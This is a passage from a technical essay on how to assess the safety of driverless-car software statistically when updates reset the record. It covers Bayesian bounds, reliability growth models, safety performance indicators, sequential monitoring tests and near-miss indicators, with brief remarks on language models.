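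The sample for judging the next update is again the number of releases, not the miles. If the company has made 20 updates and none did harm, the rate of harmful updates could still be as high as 1 − 0.05^(1/20), or 14%, at 95% confidence.

Littlewood and Strigini give a lower figure for the same situation. If a development method has succeeded n times out of n, and the observer knew nothing about it beforehand, the expected chance of another success is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After 20 successes, that is 21/22, leaving a 4.5% chance of harm. The two figures don't conflict, because the 14% is an upper limit and the 4.5% is an average. Littlewood and Strigini think even their formula is probably optimistic, because it treats every project as a trial of the same kind, and nobody has a convincing way to measure how similar two pieces of software are.

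The company also has to know that the 20 updates were harmless. It can find this out for injuries but not for deaths, because it would take 5.5 billion miles, or more than 27 years of driving at this pace, to show that each of the 20 versions was no worse than human drivers. So the company can't claim 20 successes on deaths, and the 14% applies only to harms common enough to measure within a quarter.

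### Why small updates are not exempt

One objection to this view is that most updates are small. If a new version differs from the old one in a few dozen lines of code out of millions, it seems unreasonable to treat the car as a new one with no history.

In other kinds of engineering, this objection is often sound. Designers find the weakest part of a trusted machine, replace it, test the new part and run the improved machine long enough to build a convincing record. Littlewood and Strigini accept that a series of such steps could turn an ordinary product into an extremely reliable one. Even then, strengthening one part of a structure sometimes shifts the strain to another part that can't bear it.

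They say that software is worse because it lacks continuity. If a beam holds ten tonnes, an engineer can be confident that it will hold nine, and that a slightly thicker beam will hold at least as much. Engineers can't reason this way about a program, because two nearly identical inputs can send it down different branches. Changing one character can reverse a decision, so the size of an edit is a poor guide to the size of its effect.

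A small change in conditions can also invalidate a reliability record. The European rocket Ariane 5 reused software from Ariane 4. In a 2016 talk on his paper with Littlewood, Ladkin explained that one input took values outside those seen on Ariane 4. This caused an unanticipated error on every redundant channel, and the rocket was lost.

The continuity argument shows that a small edit can have a large effect, but not how often it does. Littlewood and Strigini cite evidence that some large systems eventually reach a point where the next fix is as likely to reduce reliability as to improve it, but that doesn't mean a typical fix is disastrous. Treating every update as a completely new system is the safe assumption when an assessor knows nothing about the change, but it ignores whatever the assessor does know, which can be a lot.

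An engineer can sometimes justify keeping the old evidence by limiting which parts of the system a change can affect. Littlewood and Strigini recommend putting separate functions on separate hardware, protecting each program's memory from the others, and making safety monitors as independent as possible of the main controls. If an update to a car's music player cannot affect the brakes, the braking record still applies after the update.

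The strict view also gives a reason to leave proven software alone. Ladkin describes a company whose industrial sensors haven't had a software failure in decades. Because the software predates IEC 61508, the standard would require the company to rewrite the software for new safety-critical uses. That would replace a long, good record with hardly any record. In his 2016 talk, he asked the audience to imagine riding in a mine lift whose safety software was either a version that had run for 15 years without failing or a perfectly documented rewrite on its first trip.

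A robotaxi company usually can't keep an old software version forever, because roads change and security holes need patches. Engineers also have to repair any fault they find that could kill someone. On the strict view, the repair restarts the count, so the company can claim less about its safety record, even though the car may well be safer.

### How far this applies to learned systems

Littlewood and Strigini were discussing handwritten programs. The argument applies unevenly to modern driving software and language models, which get much of their behavior from training.

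Continuity is a little less of a problem. In a neural network, a small enough change to the weights, the numbers set by training, produces only a small change in the raw output. But a slight change in a score can change whether a car brakes, and one different word from a language model can change everything that follows. Continuity therefore rarely gives an assessor a useful limit on how much worse a new version could be. However, learned systems often fail more under recognizable kinds of stress, such as fog or darkness, so testers can make conditions harder than normal, as they would for a mechanical part.

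Limiting what an update affects is harder. Retraining can change every weight in a network, and engineers usually can't identify a part that handles pedestrians and show that the update didn't change its behavior. They can still put a separate safety monitor around the network, as in the case where Zhao and colleagues thought a roughly constant accident rate was plausible. If the monitor stays the same when the network is retrained, only some of its record still applies, because the retrained network may get into different situations and so give the monitor a new operational profile.

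Some of Ladkin and Littlewood's conditions are easier for language models to meet than they seem. A model that chooses its words partly at random isn't deterministic, but its failure probability can still be constant if its weights are fixed and each use draws new random numbers. A chat that starts from a blank state can count as one trial, like one use of a reactor protection system that resets afterward. An assistant that carries memories between chats is more like the operating system.

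Detecting every failure is probably the hardest condition to meet for a language model. A serious car crash leaves damage and usually a police report, while a wrong answer about a drug dose may leave no trace if the user believes it. If nobody checks the answers, a record of millions of chats without a reported error can't support a zero-failure bound, even for a version that never changes.

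## The view that old evidence can be carried forward at a discount

On the strict view, a fleet that has driven a billion miles without a death but updates its software every quarter can count only the 50 million miles driven on the latest version. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement*, think it reasonable to object that this rule is too harsh. A small change can make software far less reliable, but it rarely does, so the old record is only a little less relevant than before, although it is hard to work out how much less.

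Engineers have two ways to carry old evidence forward at a discount. Reliability growth models extrapolate the trend of failures from earlier versions to the latest one. Conservative Bayesian inference starts from an assessor's confidence that the latest change did no harm, and calculates the lowest confidence in the new version that is consistent with that judgment.

### Extrapolating the trend

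A reliability growth model is designed for a system that engineers repair each time it fails. They run the system, record how long it lasted, fix the fault and run it again. If the fixes help, failures come further apart, and the engineers fit a curve to that trend to estimate how reliable the latest version is.

The Crow-AMSAA model takes its name from Larry Crow and the US Army agency where he developed it. Its curve is

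N(t) = λt^β

where N(t) is the expected number of failures by the time testing has lasted t hours. In this formula λ is only a scaling constant. The failure rate is the slope of the curve, λβt^(β−1), which falls over time if β is below 1, stays constant if β is 1 and rises if β is above 1.

Littlewood and Strigini give test data for a command and control system that can serve as an example. The 40th failure came after 6,380 units of running time and the 130th after 74,364. For the curve to pass through both points,

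β = ln(130/40) / ln(74,364/6,380) ≈ 0.48

and λ is about 0.6. The slope at the end of the test is 0.48 × 130 / 74,364, or one failure per 1,190 units. Dividing the total running time by the number of failures would give one per 572, so the model rates the final version as about twice as reliable as the average over the whole test.

Littlewood and Strigini used a different growth model, which gives 1,054 units for the final version. Their estimates show how the gains slow down.

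| Failures so far | Total running time | Estimated mean time to next failure | Running time ÷ mean time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 6,380 | 289 | 22 |
| 70 | 16,186 | 438 | 37 |
| 100 | 42,015 | 776 | 54 |
| 130 | 74,364 | 1,054 | 70 |

Testing time rose almost twelvefold, but the mean time to failure rose less than fourfold. With β at 0.48, doubling the mean time to failure takes about 3.8 times as much testing in total, and a tenfold improvement takes about 84 times as much.

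The gains slow down because some faults cause failures much more often than others. Engineers tend to find and fix those first, so each later fix removes a rarer fault and helps less. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

Butler and Finelli asked whether a growth model could reach the reliability that aircraft need. They used an experiment by Nagel and Skrivan that measured the probability of failure per input in six programs as bugs were removed. In one program, that probability fell from 0.98 to 0.00077 over the first six bugs. Butler and Finelli fitted a straight line to the logarithms of these figures, in effect assuming that each repair makes failures about four times rarer.

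The aircraft target allows a failure probability of 2.8 × 10^−15 per input, and the line reaches it once 23 bugs are removed. But the 23rd bug would cause a failure only about once in 10^14 inputs, so testers running 10 inputs a second would need about 340,000 years to find it. For the other five programs, finding the last bug would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

Testing the final version directly would take 1.14 million years, so in this example the growth model cuts the testing time only to about a third. The saving can't be much larger because engineers can't fix a bug until it appears, and the last bug they must fix is almost as rare as the failures the target allows. The straight line also overstates the rate of improvement. Most of the improvement came from two early repairs, and in each of the last three steps failures became only about 1.5 times rarer. At that pace, reaching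 the target would take about 65 more repairs instead of 17.

Driverless cars have a much easier target, and Littlewood and Strigini accept that growth models are often accurate at modest levels of reliability. For cars, the bigger problem is a bad update. Zhao and colleagues point out that a downward trend in failures doesn't mean every update helped. If the latest one made the car worse, the model won't show it until the next failure comes surprisingly early, and that failure could be a fatal crash.

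Crashes are also too rare to show a clear trend, so researchers have instead fitted growth models to disengagements, when a human safety driver takes over from the software. Zhao and colleagues consider disengagements a poor measure of safety. A nervous driver may take over needlessly, and a driver who has come to trust the software may miss a real danger. Drivers may also become less alert as the software improves, so disengagements can fall partly because drivers miss more dangers.

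Zhao and colleagues still find the trend useful for planning road tests, and they suggest using a growth model's forecast as a starting belief in conservative Bayesian inference. Researchers would first have to check that forecasts made with 99% confidence come true about 99% of the time, which they have rarely done.

### From partial beliefs to a worst case

An ordinary Bayesian analysis needs a prior, which is the probability the assessor assigns to each possible failure rate before the test. Few people could justify a prior in that much detail, and when a record contains few or no failures, the result depends heavily on the prior. Conservative Bayesian inference requires only one or two beliefs that the assessor can defend. It then finds the lowest confidence that any prior consistent with those beliefs would give.

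Zhao and colleagues apply this to the human death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. Suppose design checks and tests of a car's safety systems have made an assessor 90% sure that it is at least 100 times safer than human drivers. The worst prior puts that 90% at exactly 100 times safer and the other 10% just above the human rate, because a car that is only slightly too dangerous is the hardest to rule out with a clean record.

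The odds that the car is safe enough therefore start at 9 to 1, and 95% confidence requires 19 to 1. After n miles without a death, the odds are

9 × e^((p − ε)n)

where p is the human rate and ε is one-hundredth of it. They reach 19 to 1 after 69 million miles, a quarter of the 275 million that RAND's calculation requires. An assessor who was only 10% sure at the start would need 476 million miles.

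The saving comes entirely from the starting belief, and someone who began 95% sure wouldn't need any miles. The starting belief also limits what the assessor can claim, because no amount of clean driving can show that the car is more than 100 times safer than human drivers.

The method requires many more miles once a death has occurred. After one death, the assessor who started 90% sure would need 3.9 billion miles to support a rate of 0.41 deaths per 100 million miles. A standard Bayesian analysis that gives every rate the same prior weight would require 1.15 billion.

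### From one season to the next

The same method can handle a change in conditions if the assessor adds a belief about how the old and new conditions compare. In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) consider a car that drives in one city, first in autumn and winter and then in spring and summer. They measure driving in scenarios, short sequences of traffic events, and want to show that the car fails in at most one summer scenario in 1,000.

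Their assessor starts with three beliefs:

- 80% confidence that the car fails in no more than one winter scenario in 10,000
- 80% confidence that the same is true in summer
- 90% confidence that the car is no more likely to fail in summer than in winter

The third belief is based on the weather and traffic. In the example, difficult scenarios make up 14% of winter driving and 9% of summer driving. These figures support the direction of the claim, but the authors don't derive the 90% from them.

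Many priors fit these beliefs. The table shows one of them and how well each of its possibilities explains a record of 1,000 winter and 200 summer scenarios without a failure.

| Prior weight | Winter failure probability | Summer failure probability | Chance of a clean record | Weight × chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.887 | 0.621 |
| 10% | 1 | 0.0001 | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | just over 0.001 | just over 0.001 | 0.301 | 0.030 |
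| 10% | 0 | just over 0.001 | 0.819 | 0.082 |

The car meets the summer target in the first two rows. By Bayes' theorem, the assessor's confidence after the test is the last-column total for those rows, 0.621, divided by the total for all four, 0.733, or 84.7%. Most of the remaining doubt comes from the bottom row, where the car never fails in winter but falls just short of the target in summer. A clean winter record, however long, can't count against that possibility.

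Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues report a larger benefit. With 200 clean summer scenarios, the guaranteed confidence rises from 84.4% with no winter record to 89.9% with 1,000 clean winter scenarios. They estimate that the 1,000 winter scenarios replace about 120 summer ones, so an old scenario is worth roughly an eighth of a new one. They also find that the benefit levels off because the starting beliefs limit how much a longer winter record can add.

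The 89.9% is too high to be the worst case under the stated beliefs, because the prior in the table fits all three and gives 84.7%. A formula that Salako and colleagues derived for the same kind of beliefs also gives 84.7%, compared with 82.7% without the winter record.

The exchange rate holds up better. By the older formula, 1,000 winter scenarios replace about 160 summer ones. But confidence peaks at about 86% after roughly 2,200 winter scenarios, then falls as more clean ones come in.

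Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern and called it "too good to be true". As the winter record gets longer, a car that never fails in winter becomes a better explanation for it than a car that occasionally does. In the worst-case prior, the car that never fails in winter is the one that isn't good enough in summer. Salako and colleagues expect readers to object that nobody would believe this, and they agree that experience wouldn't normally support it. But the stated beliefs don't exclude it, so the assessor has to find evidence for a further belief that rules it out.

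The car itself never changes in the seasonal study. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave software updates to future work, although their introduction lists updates and retraining among the changes that make old evidence uncertain.

### From an old version to a new one

Zhao and colleagues had already applied the method to updates in a 2020 paper, using the same formula for a new city and a new version. Suppose version A has driven 69 million miles without a death, just enough to show with 95% confidence that it is as safe as human drivers. How many miles version B must drive then depends on how sure the assessor is that it is no worse than A. The last row below comes from putting 50% into their formula.

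| Confidence that B is no worse than A | Further miles B needs without a death |
|---|---|
| 100% | none |
| 99% | 19 million |
| 80% | 170 million |
| 50% | about 300 million |

An assessor who is 80% sure that B is no worse than A would have to drive B more than twice the 69 million miles that A needed with no earlier record. B needs more miles because the assessor starts from different beliefs about the two versions. For A, the assessor was 90% sure that the design met a very demanding goal. For B, they have only the comparison with A. If the evidence about B's own design is just as strong, the assessor should use it. Salako and colleagues found that the exact level of confidence that B is an improvement doesn't affect the result when it is lower than the confidence that each version meets its goal.

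The formula behind these figures grew out of work on replacing safety equipment. *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) considers cases such as a reactor protection system that engineers replace with one they think is better. Suppose the engineers know the old system fails once in 1,000 demands and are 90% sure the new one is no worse. Before any testing, the worst-case expected failure probability of the new system is about 0.1, because the remaining 10% allows for a system that fails on every demand.

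A little testing removes that extreme possibility. In a similar example, the engineers are 99% sure that the old system fails no more than once in 1,000 demands. Ten demands without a failure on the new system reduce the worst case to 0.005, and 1,000 reduce it to 0.00104. But it can never fall below 0.001, because the engineers have stated only that the old system probably achieves 0.001 and that the new one is probably no worse. To go lower, they need some reason to think that the old system may have no faults. If they give that a 50% chance, 10,000 demands without a failure reduce the worst case to 0.000037.

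Littlewood and colleagues also showed that reusing beliefs about the old system as the prior for the new one can be too optimistic, even if the assessor is certain that the new system is no worse. This approach seems cautious, but in one of their examples it gives an expected failure probability of about 0.000009 after 100,000 clean demands, while the true worst case is 0.000026. The reused prior leaves out the possibility that the improvement replaced a fault that testing would find quickly with a rarer one that testing will probably miss.

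### When a cautious estimate is too optimistic

The method's worst-case guarantee holds only for the data and assumptions the assessor supplies. Salako and Muhammad show what can go wrong when the data lack detail, in a study of a monitor that checks a car's planned movements and decides whether to intervene. The monitor can fail by intervening needlessly or by missing a danger, but a coarse log may record only that it failed.

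The detail missing from the coarse log makes no difference until the monitor fails, when it can matter a great deal. In the paper's example, the monitor makes about 900 billion correct decisions before it fails once. An assessor who knows which kind of failure it was needs about 10 trillion more correct decisions to get back to 95% confidence. An assessor who has only the coarse log would calculate that about a thousandth as many are needed.

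That example assumes that both kinds of failure are always possible. If the assessor sets a minimum probability only for the two kinds combined, and knows which kind occurred, the assessor can never regain confidence. In the worst case, a good monitor makes only the other kind of mistake, so the recorded failure must have come from a bad monitor. If a coarse log doesn't show which kind occurred, a good monitor could still have produced the failure.

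Salako and Muhammad recommend repeating the calculation for every combination of failures that fits the log and using the lowest result. They also warn that their bounds apply only between significant software updates or changes in driving conditions.

The usual calculation also assumes that successive trials are independent. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, show that an assessor can instead include doubts about independence in the stated beliefs. When Salako and Muhammad did this for their monitor, confidence rose at first as the clean record grew, then fell toward zero. A very long clean record might come from a long stretch of easy conditions, and an assessor who doubts independence more gives that explanation more weight.

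### What could justify "no worse" after retraining

A clean record on the old version reduces the miles needed to test the new one only if the assessor is very sure that the update did no harm. In the example from Zhao and colleagues, lowering that confidence from 99% to 80% adds about 150 million miles. Engineers and regulators often rely on such a belief informally, but in 2020 Littlewood and colleagues knew of no real case in which anyone had quantified it.

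Salako and colleagues describe several kinds of evidence that could support carrying old evidence forward. The strongest comes from adding an independent safety monitor to an otherwise unchanged system, because the new system should then fail only where the old one would have failed too. Repairing a known defect and leaving everything else alone is weaker evidence, because repairs sometimes introduce new faults. Better development methods are weaker still, since they improve the average product but an individual one can still turn out worse than its predecessor.

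Retraining a driving network fits none of these descriptions well, because it can change the network's behavior in any situation and cause mistakes that an existing safety monitor doesn't catch. Better training methods provide evidence only about the typical result.

The developer's past updates could also provide evidence, but a company can't tell which of them made fatal crashes slightly more likely. For ordinary bug fixes, Littlewood and colleagues suggest 50% as a cautious figure, reasoning that programmers more often make things better than worse. But at 50%, version B would need about 300 million further miles, more than RAND's calculation requires with no earlier record.

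Testing before release is more promising. Zhao and colleagues suggest fast simulation, a library of regression tests and training methods that build in safety constraints. A developer can run both versions through the same million simulated scenarios overnight and compare the results. This gives good evidence about failures the simulator reproduces, such as hitting a pedestrian who steps out from behind a van, but much less about situations nobody thought to simulate. Zhao and colleagues say that to justify extrapolating a safety trend, a developer might need a sound argument that every update makes the car more reliable, an argument they describe as "yet to be invented, perhaps infeasible".

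If nothing supports the belief, the old miles drop out of the calculation, leaving the assessor with only the new version's own miles and any design evidence that applies to it. Suppose the design evidence makes the assessor 90% sure that the new version is 100 times safer than human drivers. If the fleet then drives 50 million miles in a quarter without a death, the assessor can be 94% sure that the new version is at least as safe as human drivers, but nearly all of that confidence comes from the design evidence.

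A large fleet can test each version's injury rate directly, so it doesn't need the old record. For deaths, the old record could save hundreds of millions of miles of testing, but only if the assessor is almost certain that the update didn't make rare fatal failures more likely, which is the hardest kind of harm to rule out before release. A company without that certainty can still release the new version to a few cars first, so that fewer people are exposed if it is worse.

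## The view that continuous monitoring should replace a one-time demonstration

Releasing a new version to a few cars first helps only if someone watches those cars and is ready to withdraw them. Some engineers and regulators think all safety evidence should be handled this way. They argue that no record from before release can settle whether a system is safe, so developers have to keep gathering evidence for as long as people use it and act on what they find.

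Kalra and Paddock drew this conclusion from their own mileage figures. They expected doubts about driverless cars to remain even after simulation and other new kinds of testing, so they called for "planned adaptive regulation". Regulators would use pilot studies, have safety boards review the results on a schedule, and change the safety requirements as they learned more about the cars.

Assessments before release can also be badly wrong. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024) give the Boeing 737 MAX and the Fukushima nuclear plant as examples in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*. In a workshop talk, Strigini (2025) showed how much this possibility matters. Suppose 90% of newly certified airliner types have a one-in-10-million chance of an accident per flight, but the other 10% have a one-in-100 chance. A passenger on a new type then faces a risk of about one in 1,000 per flight,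 nearly all of it from the chance that the certificate is wrong. By Bayes' theorem, 500 early flights without an accident would reduce that risk to about one in 135,000.

### Letting the fleet grow with confidence

In *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) calculate how fast a developer can expand a fleet based on the fleet's clean record. They calculate a "confidence horizon", which is how much longer the system can run before the chance of a mishap exceeds an agreed limit, rather than trying to show that the failure rate is low for the system's whole life.

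The assessor starts with a probability P that the system has no dangerous faults at all. Conservative Bayesian inference supplies the worst case for the rest. If x is the chance that a faulty system would have produced the same clean record, the chance of running k times as long again without a mishap is

(P + (1 − P)x^(k+1)) / (P + (1 − P)x)

The assessor uses the value of x that makes this chance lowest. When P is 92% and k is 5, that chance is 95%. If a fleet has driven a million miles without a mishap, the assessor can therefore be 95% confident that it will drive another five million without one.

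A growing fleet covers those miles sooner. If a factory adds the same number of cars every month, total mileage grows with the square of time. Reaching six times the present total then takes √6, or about 2.45, times the period already elapsed in total, so the horizon is 1.45 times that period.

| Starting confidence that there are no dangerous faults | Further operation at 95% confidence (multiple of past operation) | Further time if the fleet grows steadily (multiple of elapsed time) |
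|---|---|---|
| 93% | 10 | 2.32 |
| 92% | 5 | 1.45 |
| 82% | 1 | 0.41 |
| 50% | 0.2 | 0.10 |

A sudden expansion shortens the horizon. If the company in the second row quadruples production after five years, its horizon falls from 7.2 years to 4.5 and takes about three years to recover. The company can avoid such a drop by expanding in steps.

For cars on public roads, Bishop and colleagues apply the method only to an early trial. Their decision maker is 80% sure that a car has no more than one accident per 100 million kilometers, and wants 90% confidence that no accident will happen during the trial. Future driving can then be up to three times past driving. One car runs for a month, then three cars for a month, then nine for a month. Those 13 car-months support another 39, enough to keep nine cars on the road for 4.3 months.

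Growing a fleet of cars slowly helps because the company needs time to notice and understand a failure, and a small fleet does less harm in the meantime. If the company could stop every car the moment one of them failed, a fast rollout would cause no more mishaps than a slow one.

The method requires that no mishap occurs, because a single one destroys the confidence completely, and that the chance of a mishap stays constant. Bishop and colleagues think a factory crane might meet these conditions for its whole life. A robotaxi fleet would not, because even if it matched the human death rate, it would have a 50% chance of a death within 64 million miles, which Waymo drives in about four months. Updates also end the calculation unless someone can show that they don't reduce safety.

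Philip Koopman, a researcher on driverless-car safety, rejects this use of test miles. *SCSC Talk* (2022), a summary of a lecture Koopman gave to safety engineers, argues that the practice exposes the public to undue risk, even when it starts from a belief that the system is "probably perfect". Koopman thinks releasing updates in phases has the same problem. *Test-centric safety assurance* (2022), another outline of the lecture, concludes that testing cars with nobody at the wheel is itself unsafe.

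The table supports part of this objection. An assessor who starts with even odds that the system has no dangerous faults can add only a fifth to the system's past operation, so permission to expand depends mostly on the starting belief. Bishop and colleagues agree that this belief must come from design and verification, and they doubt that anyone could justify a high probability of zero faults for a complex road vehicle. The remaining disagreement is whether weaker evidence justifies even a small trial.

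### Indicators that an assumption has failed

Koopman would base decisions to expand operation on the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, requires developers to check that argument in operation with safety performance indicators. In *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (2021), Koopman defines an indicator as a measurement with a threshold that tests a claim in the safety case, and credits Aaron Kane with much of the idea.

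Whether a camera can acceptably miss 1% of pedestrians depends on the car's other sensors, so the miss rate isn't an indicator on its own. Suppose the safety case claims that the camera misses no more than 2%, which is good enough given the other sensors. If the camera starts missing 3%, the claim is false, and the developer has to find out why, even if nobody has been hurt.

Missed detections are a leading indicator because they can reveal a problem before a crash, which is a lagging indicator. A single crash doesn't necessarily invalidate a safety case that allows one incident per 100 million kilometers, because occasional incidents are expected at that rate. Someone has to look across the whole fleet to tell whether there are too many.

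Loba, Graubohm and colleagues (2026), in *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design*, show how a monitored indicator can lead to a decision. Their example is a driverless truck that isn't designed for heavy snow. The developer claims in the safety case that the truck will recognize heavy snow and bring itself to a safe state, and therefore tracks how often the truck misses snowfall. If it misses snowfall too often, the developer may find that the threshold was wrong and recalibrate it. If the threshold was right, the developer may have to change the sensors or restrict where the truck drives, then revise the safety case.

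Recalibration is the weak point, because a developer can also use it to remove a warning by moving the threshold. In *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators*, Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues (2024) propose a second layer of indicators to check that the first layer works as expected. An outside reviewer would be a stronger safeguard against a developer who moves the threshold deliberately to remove a warning.

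After an update, the developer also has to decide which evidence to replace. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) describes a method called ReASSURE, which identifies the parts of a safety case that an update affects. This could save a lot of work after a small, contained change, but probably much less after retraining.

Most monitors report only whether a limit has been broken, and *CUBICS* (2026) notes that they usually don't give a failure probability. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (Herd, Heinemann and colleagues, 2026) turns such reports into a confidence score, with traffic cone detection software as its example. The score rises slowly while the detector stays within its limit and drops immediately when it doesn't.

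An ordinary Bayesian update would react much less. After 10,000 periods without a violation, ten bad periods in a row would lower the estimated success rate only from 99.99% to 99.89%. The faster drop suits a system that may have just changed, but it means the score is no longer the probability that the claim is true. The demonstration also took place in a simulator, which supplies the position of every cone. On a real road, the developer needs another way to find out which cones the car missed.

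### Tests that can be checked at any time

Checking an indicator repeatedly raises the chance of a false alarm. A conventional test with a 5% false-alarm rate is designed for one look at the data, after a set amount of operation. A company that ran such a test on each week's data would have a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year, even if nothing had changed.

*Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) offers a sequential test for monitoring a model after release. Before release, the developer calculates an upper bound on the model's error rate from test data. After release, the developer recalculates a lower bound on the average error rate as each new result comes in. The test raises an alarm when the lower bound exceeds the upper bound by more than a chosen tolerance, so a shift that does little harm shouldn't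 set it off.

If the true average error rate never exceeds the original rate plus the tolerance, the chance that a monitoring test ever raises an alarm stays below a chosen level, such as 5%, no matter how often anyone checks. Such tests rely on Ville's inequality, which *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) states in general form. For example, a gambler who starts with $1, can't go into debt and never gets better than fair odds has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching $20. The test works like a series of bets against the claim that the system is still good enough, and a large enough win is evidence that the claim is false.

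This guarantee holds even if conditions keep drifting after release. It requires independent results, a limit on how much any single error can count, and knowledge of the true outcome in at least some cases. It covers only false alarms and doesn't ensure that the test will detect real harm within any particular time.

A long good record can make the test slower to detect a rise in the failure rate. If a fleet's failure rate doubles after a billion miles, its average since release will have risen by only 50% after another billion. As a remedy, Podkopaev and Ramdas describe starting a new test at every point in time and acting on the first alarm from any of them. The developer then has to accept occasional false alarms and choose the average time between them.

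Running many tests also brings back some of the original problem. *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (2025) stresses that its guarantee holds over time for each threshold separately, but not for all of them together. A company that tracks 100 indicators at a 5% level could expect up to five false alarms from a system that hasn't gotten worse.

### Predictions that correct their own error rate

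A sequential test only raises an alarm, whereas adaptive conformal inference adjusts a system's predictions as outcomes arrive. Conformal methods put a range around each prediction so that it contains the truth with a chosen frequency. A car might predict, for example, the stretch of road where a cyclist will be in one second. The ordinary method sets the width of the range from past errors and assumes that past and future cases are interchangeable. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, remove that assumption with a simple rule:

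α_(t+1) = α_t + γ(α − err_t)

Here α is the target miss rate and α_t is the working rate that sets the width of range t. The term err_t is 1 if the truth fell outside that range and 0 if inside, and γ controls the size of each correction. Gibbs and Candès use a 10% target and set γ to 0.005. Each miss lowers the working rate by 0.0045, which widens the next range, and each hit raises it by 0.0005. Nine hits cancel one miss, so over time about one range in ten misses the truth.

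The proof depends on the working rate not drifting far below 0 or above 1. If it falls below 0, the next range includes everything and can't miss. If it rises above 1, the next range is empty and must miss. Because the working rate is bounded in this way, the actual miss rate after T predictions is within about 181/T of the target, or 1.8 percentage points after 10,000 predictions, whatever the data.

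Gibbs and Candès tried the method on the volatility of 12 stocks. During the 2008 financial crisis, the ordinary method's ranges failed to cover the volatility of the mortgage company Fannie Mae, while the adaptive ranges stayed close to their target.

The guarantee applies only to the long-run average, not to any particular prediction. *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction* (2026) points out that useless predictions can satisfy it. For example, a system could give an unlimited range nine times out of ten and an empty one the tenth time. A more realistic danger is that a car that does a tenth of its driving at night could miss every cyclist then and none by day, and still meet its 10% target exactly.

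Later methods try to correct more responsively. *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) aims to restore the hit rate soon after a shift, because most earlier methods adapt slowly. *Anytime Valid Conformal Prediction on Streaming Time Series* (2026) separates reliability over a procedure's lifetime from recent reliability, because one failure barely changes an average over several months but dominates an average over a week.

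None of this gives a usable guarantee about deaths. Suppose a system makes one prediction per mile and its target miss rate is the human death rate. With γ at 0.005, the possible deviation from the target would exceed the target itself until the system had driven about 18 billion miles.

### How long a doubled death rate can stay hidden

Suppose a fleet's death rate matches that of human drivers until an update doubles it. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% chance of detecting the change would need about 830 million miles of driving. At the old rate, about nine people would die over that distance, and the test would raise an alarm at 15 deaths. Kalra and Paddock's formula would give 1.1 billion miles, but it is less accurate for so few deaths.

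The table gives the mileage for a doubling and a tenfold increase from RAND's human rates. The times assume 4 million miles a week, about Waymo's current pace.

| What the company counts | Miles to detect a doubling | Time | Miles to detect a tenfold increase | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 830 million | 4 years | 27 million | 7 weeks |
| Reported injuries | 12 million | 3 weeks | 390,000 | under a day |
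| Reported crashes | 4.8 million | 8 days | 160,000 | 7 hours |

By the time the company had driven 830 million miles at the doubled rate, about 18 people would have died, nine more than at the old rate. If the company updated its cars every quarter, it would have replaced the faulty version years earlier. Monitoring deaths therefore can't protect the public from a moderately worse update, although it can catch a disastrous one. Injuries are common enough that monitoring them can reveal even a doubling while the same version is still in use.

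The safer a fleet is, the longer it takes to detect that it has become worse. Waymo's rate of serious crashes is so low that monitoring would need about 820 million miles to detect a doubling, which would take years. Monitoring would quickly detect a return to the human rate, within about 14 million miles, because that rate is nearly 20 times Waymo's present one.

### Whether near misses give earlier warning

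Supporters of monitoring reply that a company shouldn't wait for deaths. Near misses and hard braking are much more common than serious crashes, so a change in their rate should show sooner. If every fatal crash began as a near miss, the death rate would be

deaths per mile = near misses per mile × deaths per near miss

A fleet operator can measure near misses per mile quickly, but has to wait for deaths to measure deaths per near miss. An early warning based on near misses therefore still relies on the stationarity assumption that an update doesn't change how often near misses turn fatal.

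A software update can easily break the link between hard braking and danger. A car that sees a pedestrian late will brake hard, and the monitor will record it. If an update makes the car miss the pedestrian entirely, it won't brake, so hard braking could become less common as the car becomes more dangerous. An update that makes the car brake for shadows would increase hard braking without a matching increase in danger from missed pedestrians.

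An analyst may not be able to tell from the log which of these happened. Salako and Muhammad point out that a safe outcome after braking doesn't show that braking was necessary. The analyst has to reconstruct what would have happened without braking, usually by simulation, and the result depends on how the simulator models other road users.

There is little evidence on how well near misses predict serious crashes. Bishop and colleagues wrote in 2022 that the major concern was how leading indicators, including near misses, relate to actual safety. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) cite a study in which more than 90% of driverless-car crashes happened without unusual road conditions or dangerous behavior beforehand. A monitor that detects only obvious warning signs would probably miss many of those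 crashes. But the figure covers crashes in general, and serious ones may follow a different pattern.

The case for using near misses to find faults is stronger. Airlines have had to report serious incidents for decades, and Bishop and colleagues note that accident rates have fallen throughout that time. This doesn't prove that reporting caused the fall, but an investigator can learn from a single near miss without knowing how often such events lead to a death. If engineers usually remove the fault behind each incident, they can also limit the total number of accidents over a system's life. Bishop and colleagues warn that this may not work as well for learned systems, where repairs could make safety fluctuate rather than steadily improve.

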